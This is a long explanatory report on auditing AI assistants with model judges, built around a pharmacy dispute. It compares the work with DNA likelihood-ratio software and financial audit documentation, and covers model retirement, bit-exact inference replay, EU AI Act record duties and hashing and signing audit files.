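In a US federal court, an auditor could probably get a finding from either a deterministic check or a model judge admitted if a qualified person can explain and defend it. The auditor would have to describe how the scoring works, why it suits the rule being checked and how often it errs. Explaining the scoring is easy for a keyword check, because the auditor can show the court the list of keywords. With a model judge, the auditor can explain in general how the model was trained and how it produces a verdict, but can't trace a particular verdict through billions of parameters. The case for admitting a model judge's findings therefore depends more on validation.

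That validation should include the error rates Fiedler recommends publishing, measured on the version of the assistant under audit. The supplier's lawyer will probably also ask who labelled the transcripts and how often the labellers disagreed. A keyword check needs the same validation.

The auditor also needs the kind of record Ranson lacked, including the full prompt and every verdict. Federal civil procedure already requires a hired expert to disclose the facts or data considered in forming an opinion. That arguably includes any runs the auditor looked at and left out of the report, which is another reason to fix the number of runs in advance.

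If the provider that hosted the model judge has since withdrawn it, the supplier may object that it can't test the judge. Under *Weber*, the auditor's client in New York should also disclose the use of AI before offering the evidence, and prepare for a *Frye* hearing.

Once the court has admitted the finding, the pharmacy may need less certainty than a statistician would require. The corrected 95% confidence interval for the pharmacy's model judge, 6.9% to 13.1%, includes the 8% limit, so it does not establish a breach by the usual statistical convention. But most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not. If nothing else is known about the true rate, the probability that it exceeds 8% is roughly 90%, and a jury could reasonably find for the pharmacy. The same evidence would be far too weak for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

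If the case depends on particular conversations, the pharmacy can show them to the jury. Jurors can read "take two of the white ones" and decide for themselves whether the assistant told a customer what dose to take.

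## How DNA analysis and financial auditing accept results that vary

Forensic laboratories and financial auditors both issue findings that a second run or a second examiner may not match exactly, yet courts and investors rely on them. Laboratories defend their findings mainly by testing the method on samples with known answers, while auditors keep records that another auditor can follow.

### Likelihood ratios for mixed DNA

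A swab from a gun may pick up skin cells from several people. To identify them, an analyst measures short stretches of DNA at about twenty standard positions, called loci. The variants at a locus are called alleles, and each person normally has two, one from each parent. In a mixture, the analyst sees a row of peaks, one for each allele detected, and has to decide which peaks came from the same person. If somebody left only a few cells, some of that person's alleles may not show up.

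Many laboratories now use probabilistic genotyping software for this task. It compares two explanations of the same peaks and reports a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{peaks} \mid \text{the suspect contributed})}{P(\text{peaks} \mid \text{an unrelated person contributed instead})}$$

A ratio of 1,000 means that the peaks are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he didn't. The odds that he contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they aren't necessarily 1,000 to 1. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 10,000, the DNA raises them to 1 to 10. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect didn't contribute.

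### Why each run gives a different number

With ten possible alleles at a locus, one person can have any of 55 pairs, and three people can have any of 166,375 combinations. The software must also allow for how much DNA each person left and how badly it has degraded. A program called STRmix explores these possibilities with a random simulation method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with a guess about everyone's alleles and the amount of DNA from each person, then makes a small random change. It keeps the new guess if it predicts the measured peaks better, and only some of the time if it predicts them worse. After many thousands of steps, the program weights each combination of alleles by the share of steps spent on it.

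Suppose that one unknown person left the DNA, and that only two pairs of alleles could explain the peaks at a locus. The suspect has the first pair, which 2% of the population share, while 5% have the second. If the simulation gives the pairs weights of 0.60 and 0.40, the likelihood ratio at this locus is

$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 \times 0.02 + 0.40 \times 0.05} \approx 18.8$$

A second run might give weights of 0.58 and 0.42, and a ratio of 17.8. The program multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so small differences can build up. If the second run's ratio were 5% lower at each of 20 loci, its final ratio would be about 36% of the first run's. In practice, the differences usually go in both directions and partly cancel.

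Riman, Bright and colleagues explain in *A collaborative study on the precision of the Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2025) that nobody expects repeat runs to give identical ratios. They had three laboratories, including the FBI's, interpret 265 DNA profiles with the same input files and settings. Butler, Iyer and colleagues report in *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2024), a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that more than 92% of the ratios agreed to within a factor of ten.

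A tenfold change in a likelihood ratio is much larger than the pharmacy judge's change from 84 flags on one run to 79 on the next, but it often matters little in court because the ratios can run into the trillions. An expert who describes a ratio of 49 million as "very strong support" would probably describe 20 million the same way. But a tenfold change could reduce a ratio of 300 to 30, and a jury might reasonably treat those differently.

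Some programs can report a more cautious likelihood ratio that allows for sampling uncertainty. Scientists disagree about whether this makes sense, and some argue that a likelihood ratio has no uncertainty of its own because it already accounts for everything the analyst is unsure of.

### Larger gaps between laboratories and programs

Randomness in the software is usually a minor source of variation. In *STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation*, participants interpreted the same samples with the same program. Their results differed most because they assumed different numbers of contributors. Which loci they chose and how they processed the raw measurements also affected the results more than run-to-run variation did.

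Butler and colleagues describe two wider comparisons. In one, a proficiency test, participants used several programs. In the other, Greenspoon and colleagues analyzed the same mixtures with STRmix and a rival program, TrueAllele.

| What differed | Material | Likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 265 profiles | More than 92% within a factor of 10 |
| Participants' choices | One sample with little DNA | 20,000 to 8 million, while five participants excluded the person or found the comparison inconclusive |
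| Participants' choices and program | One four-person mixture | 100 to 10²⁸, plus seven false exclusions |
| Program | 152 comparisons | 52% within a factor of 100, 26% at least a factor of 10,000 apart |

Many of the large gaps between STRmix and TrueAllele would not have changed an expert's conclusion, but Greenspoon and colleagues found 14 that might have. In the worst case, TrueAllele's ratio was strong evidence against a person's presence in the mixture, while STRmix's was strong evidence for it. The programs differed in how they treated missing alleles and stutter, the small false peaks that copying DNA in the laboratory creates next to real ones.

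The two programs also gave different results in a New York murder case, *People v. Hillary*. TrueAllele's results on scrapings from the victim's fingernails were inconclusive, so the prosecution had the data reanalysed with STRmix. According to STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, the victim's DNA outweighed the other contributor's by about 100 to 1, and eleven alleles corresponded to the defendant's.

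In *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (2016), Judge Felix Catena excluded the STRmix results because the state police laboratory had never validated STRmix on its own samples, not because the programs disagreed. The STRmix analysis had used settings from other laboratories. Cybergenetics (2016), which makes TrueAllele, reports that Hillary was acquitted.

Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele both favoured the defendant, but to very different degrees. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that he had not contributed to the DNA sample. TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. If the other evidence had put the odds at 10 to 1 that he had contributed, STRmix's result would leave a 29% chance that he had,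 and TrueAllele's would leave less than one in 100,000.

Developers of both programs replied. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping"*, point out that the programs received different inputs and that more similar inputs produce more similar outputs. Cybergenetics (2023) argues that both programs were right but that STRmix used only about 10% of the data. STRmix ignores peaks below a height that the laboratory chooses, while TrueAllele uses much smaller peaks.

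These replies plausibly explain the gap, but they also support Thompson's argument that the ratios rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions", such as the minimum peak height. A court that received only one of the two reports would not have known that the other program's result differed by a factor of at least 50,000.

### Testing a number that has no true value

Butler and colleagues write that for any given sample "there is no single, true likelihood ratio", because the number depends on the model and its assumptions. A laboratory therefore can't check a ratio of 49 million against a correct value, but it can mix DNA from known people and check that contributors get high ratios and other people get low ones.

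It can also check that the ratios are calibrated, meaning that their size is justified. Let $E$ be a possible set of peaks, $H_1$ the hypothesis that a person contributed and $H_2$ the hypothesis that someone else did. Among non-contributors, the average ratio should be

$$\sum_E P(E \mid H_2)\,\frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} = \sum_E P(E \mid H_1) = 1$$

The average ratio for non-contributors should not exceed 1, so at most one in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. If a laboratory tests 10,000 non-contributors and 50 of them score that high, the program is overstating the evidence.

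The largest ratios are hard to test this way. Butler and colleagues cite an estimate that calibrating a ratio of a billion would take more than a billion comparisons with known non-contributors, unless researchers use a statistical shortcut. Confidence in such a ratio depends partly on the model used to calculate it.

Butler and colleagues concluded that probabilistic genotyping is the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, provided the laboratory has validated it on known samples as complex as those in the case. They found that the public validation data were not detailed enough for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods were. They declined several laboratories' offers of private access because, in their view, it would only have replaced trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST. They also found that most proficiency tests used easy samples, typically with plenty of DNA from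 one or two people.

### Why appeals courts admitted the evidence

In Michigan, police found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. An analyst concluded that three people had left DNA on it, and that one of them had contributed only 7% of the DNA, or about eight or nine cells. The software STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favour of Gissantaner being a contributor. The trial judge excluded this evidence, focusing on the state police laboratory's failure to validate the software properly for such a complex sample, according to Duke Law (2020).

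A federal appeals court reversed that decision in *United States v. Gissantaner* (Sutton, 2021), holding that STRmix satisfied the *Daubert* factors. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had addressed the program, and more than 45 US laboratories used it. In a study of 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a mixture, STRmix wrongly favoured inclusion about 1% of the time, mostly with low likelihood ratios. The Michigan laboratory had also tested mixtures with even smaller contributions than the one on the gun.

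The trial judge had wanted tests by people independent of the developers. Sutton answered that peer review was generally enough and that at least two studies were independent anyway. The laboratory also had not supplied the likelihood ratios or false-positive rates from its tests on similar mixtures. Sutton treated this omission as a matter for cross-examination, not a reason to exclude the evidence.

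That is a reasonable way to apply a rule about admissibility, but a juror would need those missing figures. Nobody can work out from a 1% error rate across many comparisons how often the method fails with nine cells. Butler and colleagues later warned against applying such overall figures to a specific case. Even a correct match would not prove that Gissantaner held the gun. Sutton noted that Gissantaner's cells might have reached it through a handshake with his roommate.

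### The dispute over source code

Defendants have also objected that they can't inspect the programs. In *People v Wakefield* (2015), a New York case, the defence expert was among those who criticized this kind of software as "black box" technology. The court answered that the test was general acceptance among scientists, not unanimous endorsement.

Bove (2026), in *United States v. Anderson*, rejected a demand for TrueAllele's full source code. The program had given a ratio of 11.5 trillion linking Hunter Anderson to a gun. Anderson's lawyers had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and access to a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 DNA profiles to test. Bove reasoned that the program was testable because these resources let the lawyers look for failures. Cybergenetics had also run five programs from other companies or researchers on the same profiles and obtained similar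 ratios.

A defence expert testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines of code. He had seen some of TrueAllele's source code in an earlier case, though less than he wanted. The defence did not connect that average to any particular error in the program. The government's expert, who founded Cybergenetics, estimated that the chance of a false match at this ratio was about one in 146 trillion, which is too small for any experiment to check by direct counting.

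Bove's argument is persuasive for errors that ordinary tests would reveal. It is weaker for a bug that appears only under unusual conditions, as some of Horizon's did, because the defence would have to think of testing those conditions. Comparing the results of different programs can help. Butler and colleagues mention a comparison with STRmix that revealed a coding mistake in how another program, EuroForMix, modelled stutter.

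Appeals courts have not always accepted such evidence. Bove discusses *United States v. Russell* (2024), in which another appeals court found that a trial judge's failure to hold a hearing on STRmix was not a harmless error. That court relied largely on a draft of the NIST review. The final version dropped one of the concerns the court had cited but kept the criticism of the public data.

### The experienced-auditor test

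Financial auditors usually have no equivalent of a laboratory-made mixture, so they depend more on records of how they reached their conclusions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of US public companies, sets its documentation rules in *AS 1215*. Working papers must enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. They must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The PCAOB's background notes trace this approach to a standard for government audits.

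Suppose a company's customers owe it $10 million, and its managers expect never to collect 3% of that. An auditor studies past payments and accepts the estimate. A second auditor might have insisted on 4%, a difference of $100,000. AS 1215 requires the first auditor to record enough for the second to see which evidence supported 3% and why, but it doesn't require the two to agree. The more judgement the work involves, the more detailed the records should be.

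A replay would instead require the second auditor to get exactly the same result. AS 1215 comes close to requiring this only for the selection of evidence. An auditor who checks every 40th invoice starting with number 452 must document the source, the starting point and the interval. Anyone with the invoices can then pull the same sample, much as anyone with a recorded seed can redraw a random sample.

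The standard also makes selective reporting harder. Auditors must keep significant information that contradicts their conclusions and document disagreements within the team. They must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing the report, a limit that an amendment in the Federal Register (2024) shortened from 45 days. After that, they may not delete anything, and they may add material only if they record who added it, when and why. If someone later questions whether the auditors did a piece of work, an oral explanation alone is not enough to show that they did.

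Inspectors from inside or outside the firm use the working papers to assess the audit's quality and its compliance with the rules. They can check whether the work was done and reviewed, and whether the evidence supports the conclusion, without repeating the whole audit. But the conclusion can be wrong even when the file is complete, and AS 1215 doesn't require an error rate.

Inspections of DNA laboratories have a similar weakness. Butler and colleagues found that outside auditors check whether a laboratory has performed each required type of validation study, but have no way to assess how reliable the method proved to be.

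### What carries over to model judges

An AI auditor can adopt the laboratories' practice of validating on samples that resemble the case. For the pharmacy, the labelled conversations should include difficult replies, such as those that identify tablets by colour, and the auditor should report error rates for these replies separately. A judge with 90% sensitivity overall might catch only half of the violations among them. The AI auditor also has an advantage over the DNA analyst, because pharmacists can label which replies broke the rule and so provide a reference value for the violation rate. No such value exists for a likelihood ratio.

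The stated uncertainty should cover the auditor's choices as well as variation between repeat runs. In DNA analysis, the assumed number of contributors can affect the result more than the randomness in the simulation. The prompt wording and choice of model can likewise matter more for model judges. An auditor could score a sample of transcripts with a second reasonable prompt and a second model, then report how much the rate changed.

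The experienced-auditor test also suits model judges. The file for the pharmacy's audit would contain the criteria, the full prompt, the sampling method and the human labels, including any disagreements among the pharmacists. It would also contain the verdicts from every run, because a discarded run with a different result is contradictory evidence. An experienced auditor could then read the flagged conversations and decide whether the evidence supports the finding. For disputed transcripts, the auditor should record a human reader's reasons, because the model's reasons vary too much to rely on.

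The long testing of DNA software is harder to copy in AI audits. The Michigan laboratory began training on STRmix in March 2015 and first used it in casework in February 2016. DNA programs change too, but developers or providers may replace a judge model every few months, so the model could be gone before eleven months of similar preparation were finished. Test results for the old model may not apply to the new one, and a new prompt or rule also needs testing.

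Researchers also know much more about when DNA programs are unreliable than about when model judges are. Ratios tend to become less reliable when there is little DNA, when many people contributed or when contributors share alleles. As the information in a sample decreases, the ratio usually moves towards 1, so a poor sample tends to produce weak evidence, although the opposite results from STRmix and TrueAllele show that there are exceptions. A model judge that answers only "Yes" or "No" doesn't give even this imperfect sign that the evidence is weak.

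## Running an audit again years later

Suppose the pharmacy's auditor finishes in 2026. The model judge has flagged 117 of the 1,000 conversations. The auditor corrects this figure using 400 other conversations that pharmacists labelled, and reports a violation rate of 10%. The pharmacy cancels its contract with the supplier. In 2034 the two companies are still in court, and the supplier hires a second auditor to check the finding.

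What the second auditor can check depends on what the first one kept. There are five levels of re-checking:

| Re-check | What must survive | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recount the stored verdicts | The verdicts, the human labels and the formula for the rate | Arithmetic mistakes, missing or duplicated conversations |
| Re-run the scoring code | The transcripts, the code, its settings and a way to run it | Whether the code gives the reported verdicts |
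| Re-run the same judge on the stored transcripts | The transcripts, the full prompts, the model and details of its software and hardware | Whether the judge really returned those verdicts |
| Score the transcripts with a newer judge | The transcripts, the written criteria and the human labels | Whether the reported rate was right |
| Run the audited assistant again | The assistant's model, instructions, connected data and software | Whether the assistant behaves as the transcripts suggest |

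A recount takes a few minutes if the verdicts are in a plain text file, but it can't show whether the judge was right about "take two of the white ones". It is also reliable only if nobody has altered the file since 2026, which signatures and timestamps can help to confirm.

If the transcripts survive, the second auditor can also hire pharmacists to read them. At two minutes each, one person could read all 1,000 in about 33 hours. For an audit of this size, that may well be cheaper than getting old software to work, and it checks the finding more directly.

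### Re-running old code

Suppose the first auditor also ran a keyword check. Its verdicts depend on its code, programming language and libraries, all of which can change. In Python 2, `117 / 1000` gives 0 because dividing one whole number by another drops the fraction. In Python 3, the same line gives 0.117. A violation rate of zero would be easy to spot as an error, but a new default setting in a library could change a few verdicts without anyone noticing.

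ReScience, a journal that publishes replications of computational research, held the Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge, in which it invited scientists to run the code behind papers they had published before 2010. Thirty-five researchers proposed to reproduce the results of 43 papers. By August 2020 they had written 28 reports. Thirteen of these had passed peer review, and 11 of those 13 described a successful reproduction.

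Eleven out of 13 is encouraging, but people rerunning a stranger's code would probably succeed less often. The participants were volunteers who chose which papers to try and had usually written the code themselves. In *ten year reproducibility challenge*, Broman (2020) explains that he picked a 2003 paper on tuberculosis bacteria partly because its analyses were compact and quick to run. Fifteen of the 43 papers had no report yet, and some of those attempts may have failed.

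Poor documentation was a common problem. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Challenge to scientists*, Broman thought in 2002 that he "would just remember everything forever", but later realized that people start to forget within a month. In Stanford CIS's *Challenge to scientists*, Victoria Stodden, who studies computational reproducibility, calls ten years "roughly equivalent in the software world to infinity".

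Results can stop being reproducible within four years. Lin and Zhang (2020) revisited a 2015 project whose members had packaged several search systems so that anyone with the data could reproduce the results "with a single script". In a modern computing environment, Lin and Zhang could no longer replicate the results of most of the systems.

An auditor can reduce this risk by keeping copies of the language and libraries along with the code. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes a stricter practice called reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Developers of Debian and NixOS, two versions of the Linux operating system, have put a lot of work into this.

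For a simple check, the second auditor may not need the old program. A programmer can easily rewrite a keyword search from a list of keywords and a short description of the matching rules. If the new version gives the stored verdict on all 1,000 transcripts, it is good enough for this dispute. A model judge is much harder to replace because a programmer can't rewrite a language model from a description.

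### Hosted models disappear

If the first auditor used a hosted judge, its weights (the numbers the model learned in training) never left the provider's servers. The provider will almost certainly have stopped offering the model by 2034. Recent and upcoming retirements suggest a lifetime of one to two and a half years, counting from the date in each version's name:

| Model | Version date | Retirement date | Lifetime |
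|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 30 months |

Yagubyan's 2026 study of flip rates used the two OpenAI models at the bottom of the table as its judges. Nobody will be able to repeat those runs through OpenAI's standard service after 14 January 2027. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least steady judge in Ayyagari's study, is already unavailable.

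Under its *Model deprecations* policy, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to the model fail after it is retired. Its newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, will stay available until at least 9 November 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, although it announced the end of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini only three months ahead. OpenAI also says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

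The tools around a model can disappear too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals tools, which customers used to grade outputs, and for its stored prompts. An auditor who had recorded only a prompt's ID could lose the text. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its API, and requests that include it now return an error. A script that sets the temperature to zero can therefore stop working before the model is retired.

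Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This partly addresses the loss of old models, but it gives outsiders no right to use the weights, and Anthropic is only exploring whether to keep some retired models available to the public. The commitment also doesn't cover the serving software or the batch sizes, which an exact replay may need.

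Anthropic has kept one model available after retiring it. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to developers. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declines to promise the same for every model because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

Still, if the provider had preserved the old judge's weights, the second auditor could ask it to run that judge on the stored transcripts, and a contract or a court order might require it to do so. If the provider had deleted the weights, it probably couldn't recreate them exactly because, as Hatta points out, they depend on the training data, the random numbers drawn during training, the software and the hardware.

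An auditor who uses an open model can keep a copy. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, and one with 235 billion takes up 470 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

### Recomputing a judge's output exactly

With the weights on a drive, the second auditor still has to reproduce the original rounding, which depends on batch size among other things. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that ordinary inference software can do this without a special deterministic mode, provided that somebody recorded the right facts. Cankaya ran two common engines, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on rented Nvidia GPUs. With a few exceptions, repeated runs gave bitwise identical results when these stayed the same:

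- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format that the engine used
- the way the software divided the model between GPUs
- the versions of the engine and its libraries, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size normally changes while a server is running. Recording it takes one whole number per generated token, so a judge that writes 50 tokens about each of 1,000 transcripts would add at most 50,000 numbers to the file. If the server reads some requests while writing answers to others, the record must also include which it was doing for each request and the length of each text. The record doesn't need the other users' words, or the batch sizes if the engine has batch-invariant kernels. The auditor must record the temperature and seed separately, because Cankaya's list covers only the arithmetic.

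Some hardware and software changes don't affect the results. Different GPUs of the same type gave identical results, and so did Nvidia's H100 and H200, which have the same basic arithmetic units. Updating Nvidia's CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100, another Nvidia GPU. But moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1–5%, so the exact version should be in the file.

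The exceptions were some models that store their weights as small whole numbers to save memory. Their kernels let different parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the rounding varies from run to run. One large model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gave different results for this reason even when everything on the list stayed the same. An auditor should therefore run a judge at least twice under fixed conditions before relying on an exact replay later.

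By 2034, a working A100 GPU may be hard to find. Cankaya wrote an emulator that imitates its arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The emulator adds numbers in the same order as the GPU's kernels and cuts off digits at the same points. GPUs calculate functions such as exponentials slightly inaccurately, so for these the emulator looks up the chip's actual outputs in a stored table.

Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a small 4-billion-parameter model. With PyTorch's default library for these calculations, the emulator matched individual parts of the model bit for bit on the A100, L40S and H100, at lengths from 100 to 4,000 tokens, with one exception. On the H100 with 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values in one step differed because Nvidia's library used a proprietary kernel that the emulator doesn't cover.

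The complete model also matched, but Cankaya reports that test only on the A100, with inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. The pharmacy judge's instructions and transcript could easily exceed 1,000 tokens. The emulator also doesn't yet support models that send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, as most leading models do. Cankaya hasn't built that extension but expects it to need no new kinds of arithmetic.

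Cankaya estimates the speed from the number of arithmetic operations, which is about two per active parameter for each token. Suppose the pharmacy's judge has 8 billion parameters and processes 2,000 tokens per transcript:

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 1{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 3.2 \times 10^{16}$$

On the 192-core server processor in Cankaya's example, this would take about 33 minutes. Imitating the GPU's order of addition would probably make it take at least ten times as long, or about five and a half hours. A judge with 100 billion active parameters would need about three days. Cankaya didn't derive these speeds from timed runs, so they could be quite wrong, but even a wait several times longer would be acceptable in a lawsuit that has lasted eight years.

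For a larger audit, the second auditor could replay a random sample. If a share $p$ of the stored verdicts differs from what the judge really returned, $k$ replays will find at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If 1% of 50,000 stored verdicts are false, replaying a random 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false verdict. The pharmacy's audit is small enough to replay in full, which is safer because five changed verdicts in 1,000 might move the rate across a threshold.

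### Accepting a close match

If the second auditor has only a newer type of GPU and no suitable emulator, the numbers won't match exactly. The auditor can instead use statistical matching to test whether the differences are small enough for rounding to explain. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) introduces a method of this kind for verifying a model's output despite nondeterminism.

If the judge ran at temperature zero, the second auditor could run the stored transcript and the recorded answer through the judge model, then look up the probability of each token in that answer. If each token was the most probable one or very close to it, rounding could explain any difference between the recorded answer and a new one. A token with a very low probability would suggest that the first auditor had used a different model or prompt, or that someone had changed the record.

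Cankaya's measurements give some idea of which changes a replay can detect. Moving the replay from an A100 to an H100 added some numerical noise. Using a different 4-bit number format changed the results about 27 times as much as that noise did. In a separate test with replays in both directions between the two GPUs, a different attention kernel changed them about 10 times as much. A different batch size changed them about as much as the noise did, so a close match can't confirm the batch size.

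Statistical matching is good evidence that the first auditor used the judge named in the report. It is weaker evidence about any single borderline verdict, because a small rounding difference might have reversed it. Cankaya prefers exact recomputation because it gives a simple pass or fail. In an ordinary contract dispute, a close match on nearly all the transcripts would probably be enough.

Neither method requires storing all of the judge's internal values. For exact recomputation, a hash of the values at one late step is enough. A hash can't measure closeness, though, because it changes completely if a single bit changes. To measure closeness, Karvonen and colleagues use a projection, a much shorter list of numbers that changes only slightly when the original values change slightly.

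### A newer judge and the old labels

Replaying the 2026 judge can confirm that it gave the verdicts in the file, but not that they were correct. The supplier is more likely to argue that the verdicts were wrong, and by 2034 there should be much better judges to check them.

Suppose a 2034 judge applies the same written criteria with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.995. It would flag about 10.2% of the 1,000 transcripts, compared with the old judge's 11.7%. The difference alone doesn't show which judge is right, because the old one may have raised false alarms or the new one may have missed violations. If the first auditor kept the old judge's verdicts on the 400 conversations the pharmacists labeled, the second auditor can run the new judge on them and compare both judges' errors against those labels.

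Auditors can use the same labels to correct the new rate. With PPI++, which combines human labels with a judge's verdicts, the margin of error falls from 2.1 percentage points for the old judge to 1.7 for the new one. If both corrected estimates are 10%, the 2026 interval (7.9% to 12.1%) includes the contract's 8% limit, but the 2034 interval (8.3% to 11.7%) does not. The later check could therefore show that the rate exceeded the limit, which the original audit could not.

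The first auditor should keep the labels unpublished, since a future model might train on them and appear more accurate than it is. The second auditor shouldn't use the same labels both to adjust the new judge's prompt and to measure its errors, and could set aside 100 of the 400 labels for adjusting the prompt.

The labels also record how pharmacists interpreted the rule in 2026. By 2034, pharmacists may have changed their views on whether "the usual amount is fine" counts as dosing advice. The original labelling instructions, with notes on difficult cases, would let the second auditor apply the 2026 standard.

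### Running the assistant again

The supplier might instead argue that the 1,000 conversations were unrepresentative and ask to test the assistant itself. The test would require the assistant's model, its instructions, the pharmacy's medicines database as it was in 2026, and the software that connected them. If the assistant relied on a hosted model, the provider probably withdrew that model years ago.

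Even if the assistant has been perfectly preserved, a second auditor can't rerun an old conversation just by resending the customer's messages. Suppose the assistant asked a customer which tablets she meant, and she replied "the white ones". If the restored assistant starts with a different question, her stored reply no longer makes sense. The auditor could instead supply the recorded conversation up to some point and compare only the assistant's next reply with the recorded one.

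The second auditor could also collect 1,000 new conversations and compare the violation rates. But even if the assistant hadn't changed and the scoring was perfect, the two rates could easily differ by up to 2.6 percentage points by chance. The result would also be indirect evidence, because the contract concerned conversations from 2026, which the transcripts already record.

### How long EU law requires records to last

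The EU AI Act sets different storage periods for two kinds of records about high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many hiring tools. Article 18 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19, as activeMind.legal reproduces it, requires the provider to keep any automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

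Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both duties without changing either period. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety laws. The European Commission may limit the duties where those laws already give equivalent protection. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

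Suppose a hiring tool goes on the market in January 2028 and an auditor immediately tests it with a newly released hosted judge. The provider must keep the documentation until January 2038 but might lawfully delete the first logs in July 2028. If hosted models last as long as they do now, the judge will become unavailable between early 2029 and mid-2030. In 2034, an authority could read the documentation but might have neither the logs nor the judge.

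These duties fall on the provider, so an independent auditor should agree on a storage period in the audit contract. Ten years would cover the pharmacy's dispute. Privacy law may limit what the auditor can keep, especially when conversations contain health information. If the auditor removes names before scoring, the stored text will still match the text the judge scored.

### What to store

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) provides a practical template for an auditor's records. It describes a tool that uses language models to look for hazards in engineering designs. For every run, the tool saves the software versions, model, temperature, seed and exact command. It also logs each request to the model, but by default it keeps only hashes of the prompt and response. A hash can confirm that a surviving text is unchanged, but nobody can reliably recover a lost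 text from it, so an auditor also needs to keep the full text.

For the pharmacy's audit, the file should contain:

- all 1,400 transcripts in plain text, exactly as the judge received them
- every verdict and justification from every run, with the full prompt, the temperature and the seed
- the code and formulas behind the reported rate, the keyword list, and copies of the programming language and libraries
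- for an open judge, its weights, the engine and the facts on Cankaya's list
- for a hosted judge, the exact model version, any fingerprint the provider returned, and any agreement about access after retirement
- each pharmacist's labels, including disagreements, with the labelling instructions
- the assistant's model version and system prompt, and the data it looked up in each conversation
- instructions for repeating each step, tested by someone outside the original team on a different computer

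## Proving that stored audit records are genuine

If the pharmacy's auditor used a hosted judge, nobody can rerun it in 2034 to check its verdicts. The second auditor has only a file of 117 flags, and the supplier may suspect that someone added a few of them in 2030 to help the pharmacy in court. The first auditor can address this suspicion by showing that the file has not been altered since 2026 and is complete, meaning that it includes every verdict the judge returned. Cryptography works well for showing that the file is unaltered. Proving completeness is harder and depends mostly on what the auditor did before running the judge.

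### Four tools, one file

Suppose the file is called `verdicts.csv` and lists the judge's verdict and justification for each of the 1,000 conversations.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. One common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "1" begins 6b86b273, and the hash of "0" begins 5feceb66. Changing one verdict in `verdicts.csv` would likewise produce a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the auditor emails the hash to both companies in 2026, either company can hash the file again in 2034 and compare the two, but an insurer who never got the email has to trust someone who did.

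A digital signature shows who vouched for the file. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. In RSA, a widely used signature scheme, both keys come from two secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product $n$ and a number $e$. The private key is a number $d$, which is easy to calculate from the two primes but not from $n$ alone. To sign a file whose hash is $h$, the software computes the signature $s$, and anyone with the public key can check it:

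$$s = h^d \bmod n \qquad\qquad s^e \bmod n = h$$

Here "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. With the primes 3 and 11, $n$ is 33, and $e = 3$ and $d = 7$ work. If the hash were 4, the signature would be $4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$, and the check would give $16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$. In practice, the primes have 300 digits or more, and software adds padding (extra digits in a fixed format) to the hash before signing it.

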